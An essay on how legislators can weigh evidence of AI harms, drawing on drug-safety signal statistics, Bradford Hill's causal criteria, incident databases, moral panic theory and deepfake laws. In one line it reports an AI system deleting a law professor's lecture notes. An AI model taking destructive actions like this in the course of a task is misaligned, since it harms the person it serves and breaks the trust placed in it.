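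In a criminal court, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did what the law forbids, but nobody has to prove to any standard that the forbidden conduct does harm. In a 1995 paper, Husak asks what the courtroom standard is worth if the state can make almost any conduct a crime.

### Ranking crimes before they are common

Criminologists have tried to judge how serious crimes are when there are few or no cases. In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on crimes that AI might make possible. The 31 participants were fourteen academics, ten people from government, the police and defence, and seven from companies. They considered acts that might occur up to fifteen years ahead, including some that were not yet illegal.

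Working in small groups, the participants rated each crime on four dimensions: the harm it would do, the criminal's profit (which could be terror instead of money), how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to defeat. They placed the crimes on a grid with many spaces in the middle and few at either end, so each group had to rank them against one another. The organisers averaged the results and gave each crime the lower of two sums:

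severity = min(harm + profit, achievability + difficulty of defeat)

A crime therefore scored highly only if it was both damaging and likely to succeed. Suppose one crime scores 3 for harm and profit combined but −1 for achievability and difficulty of defeat combined, while another scores 0.5 on both sums. The first gets an overall score of −1 and the second 0.5. Under Feinberg's rule, a grave enough harm can make up for a low probability. This formula never allows that, so it is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, whatever its merits for fraud.

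Fake audio and video used to impersonate people ranked highest of eighteen kinds of crime, with high scores on all four dimensions. The other crimes in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Forged art and music ranked last.

Seven years later, Maras, in *AI crime* (2026), reviewed the crimes that had come to light. Some of the forecast has held up well. The participants had imagined criminals posing as people's children on video calls to get money from elderly parents. Maras describes voice-copying frauds against grandparents, and impostors who used deepfakes to try to sell houses they did not own. In many of the voice cases, though, the victim's account is the main evidence that AI was involved. Criminals have also used chatbots to help build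 phishing websites. The workshop ranked AI-driven cyberattacks only in the middle, partly because participants doubted they were achievable, but Maras reports that criminals already use AI to write malware and find weak points in computer systems. Her review concentrates on cyberspace, so it provides little evidence about driverless vehicles, and the forecast runs until 2034.

The worst omission was sexual images, which had no category among the eighteen. The closest category was probably AI-assisted stalking. Participants rated its harm low because it targets one person at a time, though they accepted that it can be extremely damaging to that person. Sexual deepfakes also target individuals, but they became common because cheap tools let many people make them. In 2025, police in an operation involving 19 countries arrested people linked to a platform for AI-generated images of child sexual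 abuse.

Maras's cases can confirm that a predicted crime now happens, but nobody can tell whether the workshop ranked the eighteen predicted crimes correctly, because there is no worldwide system for recording AI crime.

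## How many cases are enough?

Legislators would learn little from even a complete count of AI crimes unless they also knew how many there could have been. The British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill made a similar point in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), using the London cholera epidemic of 1854. The physician John Snow had compared the customers of two water companies and found that, in the opening weeks, cholera killed 71 people per 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water by one company and 5 per 10,000 supplied with clean water by the other. The first rate was low, but it was fourteen times the second. A list of the dead would have proved much less, because a company with more customers would have more deaths among them even if its water were no worse.

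Legislators usually don't know how many times an AI system has been used, and the cases they count are only those that were reported. Reports rise with harm, but also for other reasons. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) mentions rapid growth in the use of a new product, publicity about an unfounded fear, and duplicate reports of the same case. After a news programme about a death linked to a chatbot, people who had kept quiet about their own experiences may write to a regulator. Their complaints can be genuine, but the increase in reports would not show that the chatbot had become more dangerous.

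In some industries, officials know roughly what share of incidents gets reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and American airliners were recorded in the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Officials can use a figure like that to estimate the total number of incidents from the number reported, but they have no such figure for AI.

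### The drug-safety rule

Drug regulators have worked with imperfect reports for decades, and theirs is the one field with a numerical convention for how many are enough. Doctors and patients send reports of suspected side effects to a database, such as the Yellow Card scheme in Britain, and analysts search it for signals, meaning patterns that suggest a hazard nobody has recognised. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set three minimum criteria for a signal:

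- At least three reports link the drug to the medical condition.
- The proportional reporting ratio is at least 2. This is the share of reports about the drug that mention the condition, divided by the same share for other drugs.
- The chi-squared statistic is at least 4. It measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the drug and the condition had no connection. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in twenty.

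The ratio uses the other reports as a substitute for the missing number of users. For example, suppose a regulator holds 10,400 complaints about chatbots, of which 400 concern one product, Chatbot A.

| | Mention self-harm | Mention other things | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

Self-harm appears in 3 per cent of the complaints about Chatbot A and 0.3 per cent of the others, so the ratio is 10. To calculate chi-squared, the analyst first works out how many self-harm complaints to expect if Chatbot A were no different. Of all 10,400 complaints, 42 mention self-harm, or about 0.4 per cent, and 0.4 per cent of the 400 complaints about Chatbot A is about 1.6. For each of the four cells, she squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The first cell, with 12 actual complaints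 and 1.6 expected, gives about 67, and the other three add about 3, for a total of about 70. Chatbot A easily meets all three criteria.

The signal is a reason to read the twelve complaints and look for better data, but it does not show that the chatbot caused anyone to harm themselves. When Evans and colleagues tried the criteria on fifteen newly marketed drugs, they got 481 signals from three years of reports. About 70 per cent were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13 per cent probably came from the disease the drug was meant to treat. Only the other 17 per cent needed further evaluation. Chatbots have a problem similar to the disease one, because people who are already in distress may favour a particular product.

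The criteria remain in use. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which draws on Japanese reports about antibiotics, applies all three. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, because among thousands of pairs of drugs and conditions, some will look linked by chance. The European Medicines Agency compared this kind of screening with routine monitoring and found that screening could have detected safety issues earlier in about 54 per cent of cases, according to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*.

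Making any evidence threshold stricter reduces false alarms but delays discoveries. The European Medicines Agency prefers to reduce false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a high ratio would exclude drugs that raise a risk only modestly. A modest increase in a common illness can hurt more people than a large increase in a rare one.

The method would mislead more easily with chatbots than with drugs. Suppose Chatbot B has 3 self-harm complaints among 1,000, the same share as its rivals. A television report about a suicide then prompts nine more users to complain about self-harm. Chatbot B now has 12 self-harm complaints among 1,009, a ratio of about 4 and a chi-squared of about 19, so it meets all three criteria although the product has not changed. Unrelated complaints can distort the ratio too. If billing errors had drawn 800 more complaints about Chatbot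 A, its 12 self-harm reports would have given a ratio of only 3.3.

A more serious weakness is that the ratio compares products with one another, so it can't detect a harm that all of them cause equally. The European Medicines Agency assumes that the comparison group is diverse and that most products in it are unrelated to the harm. That assumption is reasonable for a database of vaccines, painkillers and heart drugs, but much less reasonable for one containing only chatbots. The drug-safety rule could therefore help a regulator choose which chatbot to investigate first, but it would be a poor way to decide whether chatbots in general need a law.

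### From a signal to a cause

Hill's 1965 lecture is the standard starting point for deciding whether an association is causal. He recommended considering nine aspects of the association, which can be turned into questions about Chatbot A.

| Hill's heading | Question about Chatbot A |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is self-harm among its users than among similar people who don't use it? |
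| Consistency | Do different researchers, in different places, find the same thing? |
| Specificity | Does the excess appear only in one kind of harm or one group of users? |
| Temporality | Did the distress begin before or after the person started using it? |
| Gradient | Do heavier users come to more harm? |
| Plausibility | Can anyone explain how the conversations would lead to self-harm? |
| Coherence | Does the explanation fit what psychiatrists already know? |
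| Experiment | Does self-harm fall when the company changes the product? |
| Analogy | Has a similar product done similar harm? |

Hill rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" and thought none of the nine indispensable. Specificity, for instance, can mislead, since milk once spread scarlet fever, typhoid and tuberculosis, and according to *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* it is hard to apply to drugs. Temporality would probably be the hardest question for Chatbot A, since a person may start talking to a chatbot late at night because he is already unwell. Hill raised the same doubt about tuberculosis, asking whether certain jobs caused it or attracted people who were prone to it. He thought experiments could give the strongest support, and the company is much better placed than a regulator to run them because it can change the product and watch what happens.

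Statistical tests cannot settle these questions. Hill wrote that they show what effects chance can produce and add nothing beyond that to the proof of a cause. The chi-squared of 70 for Chatbot A makes chance an unlikely explanation, but publicity and the kind of people who choose the product are still possible explanations.

Bradford Hill also thought the evidence needed should depend on the action. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do little harm, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or fatty food. The ladder of rules follows the same reasoning. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* adds that neither belief in a cause nor uncertainty about it is enough by itself to decide whether to act.

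### When a few cases were enough

The number of cases needed depends largely on how many we would expect anyway. Hill described a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national death rates, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one expected. Deaths from other causes were about normal, and all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, yet Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call it a grave industrial hazard.

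Twenty-seven deaths were enough because the expected number was tiny and Hill knew the size of the workforce. If the expected number had been a thousand, chance alone would commonly have moved the total by about thirty in either direction, and an excess of twenty-seven could not have been distinguished from chance.

An American poisoning in 1937 needed even fewer cases. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that doctors had for some time safely used tablets and powder of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections. The S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell. It shipped the mixture around the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide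 in early September.

On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product was killing patients. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and it warned the public through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the deaths on 14 October, and one of its inspectors confirmed that eight children and one adult had died after taking the product. The agency sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining supply. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, but more than 100 people died.

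The cause was clear well before anyone had a full count of the victims. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, developed nearly identical symptoms of kidney failure soon after taking the same product. A sore throat does not normally produce such symptoms. Patients had taken the drug safely in other forms, so the likely cause was the one new ingredient, a solvent that medical journals had already reported could damage the kidneys. The evidence was strong under most of Hill's headings, and no statistical test was necessary.

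The first counts were still too low. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and none had died. The inspector asked around town and eventually found a bottle on a mill worker's fresh grave. Four of the doctor's patients had died. Inspectors found the true number only by asking from shop to shop.

The deaths also exposed a gap in the law. Selling a poisonous medicine was legal, so the FDA had to seize the bottles for misbranding, because "elixir" implied alcohol and this product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to prove a new drug was safe before releasing it (*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, 1995).

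But the deaths alone did not persuade Congress. Lawmakers had known for years that the 1906 law was obsolete, and by 1937 they had settled most of their disagreements over a replacement, though the bill had stalled. The FDA's commissioner also pointed to earlier deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, another new drug, which had not led to a new law. The elixir deaths prompted Congress to pass a bill that already had a case behind it. They were also unusually good evidence for the new law's remedy, since a few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison. Ballentine, who wrote for the FDA's own magazine, credits the law with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster 25 years later.

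Few AI harms are likely to be this clear. Self-harm is common and has many causes, unlike kidney failure in a child with a sore throat, so individual deaths linked to chatbots are much harder to judge. Investigators can also use a nickel refinery's list of workers or a medicine's sales slips to find out who was exposed.

### What the AI incident databases count

Legislators looking for a count of AI harms usually turn to two public collections. One is the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database added 148 numbered incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 between November 2025 and January 2026 in Atherton's earlier roundup. The largest group in the newer batch was scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, followed by political influence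 operations, with 25.

The database's count appears to have risen 37 per cent in six months, but Atherton warns that such figures partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search back through the local press, and at least fifteen of the 148 entries concern that small country. Other entries record old events, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's totals for past years also keep changing.

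The entries also vary enormously in scale. One covers the chat service Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Another covers a machine that skipped names at a college graduation. Two Florida families who lost dogs and then received AI-generated pictures from scammers each have their own entry. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of the amount of harm.

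The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find events in news coverage. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, nearly twelve times the highest incident number that the AI Incident Database had assigned by the end of July. Much of the difference comes from what each collection counts. The hazards in the monitor's entries for 10 November include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over fifteen years and a report that Microsoft was lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Its incidents include an AI system's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered.

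The OECD says that AI incidents seem to get more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor measure of risk because it depends on how much other AI news there is. If newspapers write more about AI companies' stock prices, incidents can become a smaller part of the news even if more people are being hurt.

Both collections provide useful case evidence and can help a legislator find witnesses, but they can't show how common a harm is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that independent databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that eight of the nine safety-critical industries it reviewed had reporting systems beyond such databases. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised system, with independent verification,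 for tracking AI harms. Such a system would probably need mandatory reporting.

### Harm that no single incident shows

Better reports would help little if officials judged each one separately. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that some harms, such as a system hurting one group more than others, become visible only when someone combines the reports.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested how much a case-by-case rule could miss. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the event falls within scope. A few events, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, trigger a response immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. For the rest, the assessor asks whether the incident shares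 a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness. The assessor then escalates the incident, sends an alert or discards it.

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied the facts to see what would change the result. They classed five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". A state-backed hacking campaign that used an AI coding tool was easy to classify because it was a distinct event, serious in itself, in which AI plainly played a part. The discarded incidents included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed any role for AI.

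The non-consensual sexual images made with the chatbot Grok were a harder case. At the peak, users were producing about 6,700 an hour. The researchers estimated that one image might score 2 or 3 for severity, below the 4 needed to escalate, while the whole pattern would score 4 or 5. An assessor who considered each image separately would therefore dismiss them all. The harm met the criteria only because the fourth lets assessors treat incidents with a common root cause as a cluster. European financial regulation already requires firms to combine related computer failures in this way. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and has no such provision.

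Even with clustering, the assessors had to use judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that, under the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm linked to chatbots reached level 4 in any category. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended partly on the assessors' sense that the harm was severe. The test also focused on missed incidents. Ten hand-picked cases, judged by the people who wrote the criteria, can show that a rule overlooks something important, but they are little help in estimating how often it would raise a false alarm.

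Psychological harm from chatbots is a further problem because it may have no beginning, no end and no separate incident to report. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, and cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If officials treat such a condition as a trigger, the trigger is always active and soon becomes meaningless, but if they wait for an event, they will miss the harm however many people it affects.

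The OpenAI figure has a denominator, but it lacks the comparison that made Snow's figures persuasive. Among several hundred million people, many would have these risk factors even if chatbots did not exist. To estimate how much ChatGPT adds, researchers would need the rate among similar people who do not use it, or a change in the product followed by a change in the rate. Without either, they can use the 500,000 figure to estimate how many users may be vulnerable, but not how many ChatGPT has harmed.

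The researchers borrow their proposal from finance, where firms expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set limit. Chatbot companies would first agree on categories of harm, then continuously measure how often each occurs, and officials would respond to abnormal changes in the rate. Companies are far from agreeing on categories, since OpenAI's overlap with those of its competitor Anthropic but do not match them. Company data would also miss some harms. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state propaganda campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

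A drawback of a tolerance is that it treats the starting level of harm as normal. If 500,000 users a week became the baseline, a company that held the number steady would never exceed the tolerance. Officials can use a change in the rate to detect worsening harm, but legislators would still have to decide whether the original level was acceptable.

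## Should public reaction count as evidence?

How much harm is acceptable depends partly on what people will tolerate, so legislators often look to public reaction. Public reaction may explain which laws they pass, or it may help to justify those laws, and the two claims need different evidence. The elixir deaths of 1937 explain why Congress acted when it did, but the best reason for the new drug law was that a few animal tests would have revealed the poison.

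### How alarm turns into law

The sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that new rules come about because "moral entrepreneurs" campaign for them. If he is right, researchers who study how an act became a crime should find that people campaigned for the law, and that the campaigners' skill mattered more to its passage than the amount of harm the act caused.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the British outcry over seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). In a moral panic, as Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, recounts, the media present some group or event as a threat to society's values, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and experts offer solutions. The alarm then fades, sometimes leaving new laws behind. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda gave five marks of a moral panic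 in 1994:

- Concern: some conduct makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those responsible as villains, or "folk devils".
- Consensus: the reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate how common the conduct is or how much it threatens them.
- Volatility: the alarm arises suddenly and can vanish as quickly.

If this theory is right, we would expect lawmakers to pass laws in a burst while the alarm lasts, with little relation to measured harm. Garland thinks consensus has become rarer since the 1960s because more media outlets carry dissent and the targets of the alarm have more defenders.

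In his work on how problems reach the legislature's agenda, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a potential "focusing event" in 1997 as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm, or reveals possible harm, to a particular place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill was one, and it ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution. But *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, stresses that many disasters change nothing. School shootings, for example, get a lot of attention but seldom lead to new policy.

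A focusing event is sudden, so slow harms should have more trouble getting attention. Distress linked to chatbots, which has no clear beginning or end, might reach the agenda only when one death comes to represent the wider problem. But a problem can reach the agenda without a sudden event. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded over months, yet it had a profound effect on the agenda of Congress.

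Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how alarm can grow without new facts. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. People who know little about a danger also tend to adopt what others seem to believe, and people with doubts may hide them to avoid disapproval. Each person who voices alarm makes the danger easier to recall and doubts harder to express. The same facts can lead to calm or panic, depending on the first reports, and campaigners can deliberately start one of these "availability cascades."

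Their main example is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, where a school stood on more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste and many homes bordered the site. The canal overflowed in 1976, and two years later a resident, Lois Gibbs, began to organise her neighbours. She urged them to report every symptom, even a few extra pimples. In 1980 someone leaked a study that other scientists had not yet reviewed. It found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. President Carter ordered 700 more families to be relocated. Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

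An expert panel had already declined to endorse any of the reports of serious illness at Love Canal, and scientists later discredited the chromosome study. Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone, although Americans still ranked waste dumps among their worst environmental problems. This does not show that Superfund was a mistake, because the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a hazardous waste law before the publicity began, and a false alarm at one dump is poor evidence about the others.

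### The American computer crime laws

American legislators passed computer crime laws quickly, while several researchers were trying to measure the harm. Between 1975 and 1986, 48 states made unauthorised access to computer-based information a crime, 30 of them between 1982 and 1985 (Michalowski and Pfuhl, 1991, *Technology, property, and law*).

In *Process of Criminalization*, Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce (1988) reviewed the then-recent state and federal efforts to pass computer crime laws. They found no organised opposition and no significant involvement by interest groups. The reformers were legislators and computer crime "experts", not moral entrepreneurs of the kind Becker described. The media were crucial because they supplied the data on how common computer crime was and helped define how society should respond. Hollinger and Lanza-Kaduce concluded that the laws could be understood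 as symbolic, a way to teach a new generation of computer users that property and privacy extended to data.

Press data on computer crime were unreliable. Many of the published loss figures came from a collection of cases kept by the Stanford Research Institute. Taber (1978), in *On Computer Crime (Senate Bill S. 240)*, examined more than seventy of these cases and found that nearly all of them rested on newspaper clippings. In one case, newspapers had reported the theft of computer time worth "billions", but a later estimate was under $2,000. The average loss in the collection was $450,000. When federal auditors asked government agencies for their cases, the average loss was $44,000 and the median was $6,749. The collection's average was presumably higher because small thefts rarely make the news. Taber, an IBM programmer, was arguing against a bill, but the person who compiled the collection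 also called it "biased" and "incomplete".

Legislators nonetheless wrote the media's account of computer crime into law. In the Senate bill that Taber criticised, they declared that computer crime was a growing problem and cost far more per incident than other white-collar crime. Florida passed a computer crime law in 1978, and Florida Statutes' *Legislative intent* (2025) still contains both claims in almost the same words.

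Reliable information was still scarce after most states had passed computer crime laws, as the Office of Technology Assessment (1986) advised Congress in *Computer Crime*. In one survey, 25 per cent of responding organisations had lost money to computer crime in the past year, while in another only 2 per cent of banks and 3 per cent of insurance companies reported any computer-related fraud. The press concentrated on teenage hackers, though nearly all experts agreed that employees with authorised access did far more damage. Researchers telephoned 106 police officials and prosecutors in states with the new laws and identified only 67 investigations and 32 convictions. Many of the prosecutors did not know that their state had a computer crime law.

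The episode has some marks of a moral panic. The teenage hacker became a folk devil, and fear of him far exceeded the harm he did. Becker's theory fits it much less well. But the laws may still have been worth passing. Companies often hid their losses, and some prosecutors preferred older theft laws with heavier penalties, so the low number of convictions is weak evidence of how much crime there was. The Office of Technology Assessment itself accepted the case for legislation, because organisations had become much more vulnerable as they came to depend on computers. In Britain, the failed prosecution of Gold and Schifreen showed the risk of having no such law. Lawmakers had good reason to act, but public reaction was a poor guide to the size of the problem and an even poorer guide to who was causing it.

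### What a reaction can reveal

The best argument for counting public reaction as evidence is that it can expose harm missing from official figures. Victims who are ashamed or afraid may speak once others have, as may have happened with AI-made sexual images. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet. Jenkins found far more child pornography than he expected and ended up trying to raise public concern.

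People also care about things that damage figures leave out. A victim of a sexual deepfake may lose no money and need no medical treatment, so an economist adding up costs might record almost nothing. Kuran and Sunstein worry about popular alarm, but they do not want experts to decide alone. They write that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power stations, a government need not regulate bicycles first, because people may reasonably care about more than the number of lives saved. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object that expert cost-benefit analysis hides how risk rules endorse one contested view of society over another. They want procedures that respond to public opinion but are still rational and respect different world views.

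Enforcement also needs public support. Police rely on people to report crimes and give evidence, and juries have to be willing to convict. Packer's first condition for using the criminal law was that most people see the conduct as a threat. Some prosecutors in the telephone survey complained that grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring charges, had not understood computer crime cases. However, support at the height of an alarm may not last, and police have to enforce the law for years afterward.

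### What a reaction leaves out

People react most strongly to harms they can picture, and journalists and campaigners influence which ones those are. Critcher's *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) illustrates the American version of moral panic theory with the missing children campaign of the 1980s. According to Kuran and Sunstein, an organisation that wanted attention and money invented the claim that strangers were abducting large numbers of children. Selective attention can also hide a serious harm. In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) points out that false stories about "crack babies" caused an outcry, while the well-established damage that alcohol does to unborn children caused nothing comparable.

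Harm to some groups draws no public reaction. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts payments to several thousand people, and each assumes they made a mistake on a form. With no press coverage or campaign, a legislator who relies on public reaction would conclude that the software works. Public reaction can also turn against unpopular groups. People on the margins of society are the easiest to cast as folk devils, and few politicians will defend them when a proposed law treats them unfairly.

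Public outcry is best treated as a reason to look for better data, like a signal in a drug-safety database, but a lack of outcry is a much weaker reason to stop looking.

### Is the reaction out of proportion?

Legislators can check public alarm against the measured trend. In February 2007, a series of shootings in London killed five people, several of them teenagers. Politicians blamed broken families and wider social decay, and the head of London's police called for new powers and mandatory prison sentences for young people who carried guns. But police figures showed that murders and gun crime were falling. Garland treats the episode as a classic moral panic.

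The comparison refutes the claim that gun crime was rising, but not the view that the existing level was intolerable. It also does not settle worries about teenage victims in particular, because total gun crime can fall while more teenagers die. A legislator has to find out what people are complaining about before she can choose the right figures, and she needs figures that the police collected in the same way before and after the publicity.

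Another method is to compare concern about one harm with concern about others. Goode applies this to LSD, which the head of a New Jersey commission on drugs called the greatest threat facing the country in 1966. Alcohol could also cause hallucinations and reckless behaviour but provoked no similar outrage, so Goode concludes that the fear of LSD was disproportionate. Critics reply that concern and harm have no common scale. Goode answers that these critics also call the fear of LSD a reasonable response to a real danger, a judgement that requires the comparison they say is impossible. This shows an inconsistency in their position, but it does not answer a critic who declines to judge whether the fear was reasonable.

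Neither method works if nobody has measured the harm. Goode also lists clues that an alarm is excessive, such as horror stories that prove false, rare outcomes presented as typical, words like "epidemic" and "plague", and bills that suspend ordinary constitutional protections. Legislators can use these clues to decide how far to trust a campaign's claims, but not to judge how much harm there is. People use the word "epidemic" about real epidemics too, and false stories can spread as easily about serious problems as about imaginary ones. Counts of an emerging harm are patchy, so often nobody yet knows whether the reaction is excessive.

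### Which shock would move governments on AI?

At a conference in Dublin in June 2026, regulators and researchers discussed which "shock event" might lead to more regulation of AI. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that Simon MacDougall, who introduced the discussion, said the biggest event is not always the one that produces new rules. Timing, public pressure, media coverage and the way shocks combine also matter, a view close to Birkland's.

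The panel considered AI-enabled cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure such as banking. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and expected more incidents to bring more regulation. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute warned that the causes of such harm are hard to prove. He said that with social media, it took whistleblowers and companies' internal studies to produce enough evidence for action, and that private conversations with a chatbot are even harder to study. Whitehead said infrastructure was probably the "least emotive" of the three subjects, but a failure there could quickly destroy confidence in a bank.

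These predictions came from a few specialists, so they are weak evidence of how the public would react. If they are right, though, governments are likely to act first on harm to children, where the causes are especially hard to establish, and could neglect a banking risk until a bank fails.

Governments can also react before a disaster. Bracy links their new interest in AI and cybersecurity to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of weaknesses in critical software. She notes that President Trump had just signed an executive order on the subject. Birkland's definition includes events that reveal a possible harm without causing it, and such events have preceded some treaties.

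### What polls can show

A good poll avoids some of the bias in headlines, because a random sample includes people whom no reporter would call. But polls tend to show support for rules in general and seldom for a particular rule. After the publicity about Love Canal, 80 per cent of Americans favoured prompt federal action to find and clean up dangerous waste sites. Congress still had to decide who would pay, which sites to clean first and how thoroughly to clean them. After the 2007 shootings, 80 per cent of British voters agreed that family breakdown and a lack of discipline at home were partly to blame for gun culture, but that did not show whether teenagers with guns should face mandatory prison sentences.

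Kuran and Sunstein argue that 80 per cent support for a massive clean-up does not prove that the clean-up would please even a majority. Some respondents may say what they think is respectable, and others may have heard only one side. They recommend anonymous polls, which make it safer to give an unpopular answer. They also see value in the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative" polls, in which a sample of people discuss an issue for several days before giving their opinions, as long as participants can answer anonymously throughout.

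Polls on AI rules face the same difficulty. If a pollster asks whether the government should do more to regulate AI, a person who wants chatbots to identify themselves and a person who wants to ban them will both say yes. A mandate this broad also encourages campaigners to add their own causes. In *AI rules cannot mimic the chaos*, Hallas, who lobbies for British startups, complains that people asked for the Online Safety Act to deal with everything from ticket touts to edited photographs. His members have an interest in fewer rules, but legislators who rely on a general demand for "AI rules" do run the same risk.

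A pollster who wants to help legislators choose a rule has to describe the rule and its drawbacks. She might ask adults whether they would show identification before using any chatbot, so that companies could keep children away from chatbots that discuss suicide. Some people who favour regulating AI would probably say no.

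## What evidence lay behind the laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots?

Since 2019, American legislators have written rules on sexual deepfakes, on election deepfakes that falsely show a politician saying or doing something, and on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. The evidence was much better for some of these rules than for others. The rules have also fared differently in court, because American judges apply their own standard of evidence to laws that restrict speech.

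### Sexual deepfakes before the TAKE IT DOWN Act

AI-made pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses appeared on Reddit in late 2017. Making one took some skill and many pictures of the victim. By 2023 an app could do it with one photograph of the victim in clothes, and the victims included schoolchildren. In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, used such an app on pictures of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and several of her friends, and the results spread on Snapchat. Berry's family spent about nine months trying to get the images taken down, until a senator's office intervened. Also in October 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that classmates had made fake nudes of them.

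Two surveys gave Congress a rough idea of how common sexual deepfakes of young people were. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington research and advocacy group, reported in 2024 that 15 per cent of high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. That figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, because a thousand students may hear about one case. Thorn, a child-protection charity, asked about victims directly in a 2025 survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and 6 per cent said someone had made such images of them. Self-reports can be too high or too low, but even a third of that rate would mean several victims in a typical high school.

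Nobody seriously disputed the cause of the harm, since the image itself is the injury. It was less clear whether existing law left a gap. Nearly all states have now banned sexual deepfakes, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, and most had done so before Congress acted. Federal law on child abuse images already covered sexually explicit fakes of real children. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. States therefore had little power to make a platform remove an image, which was the help Berry's family needed most.

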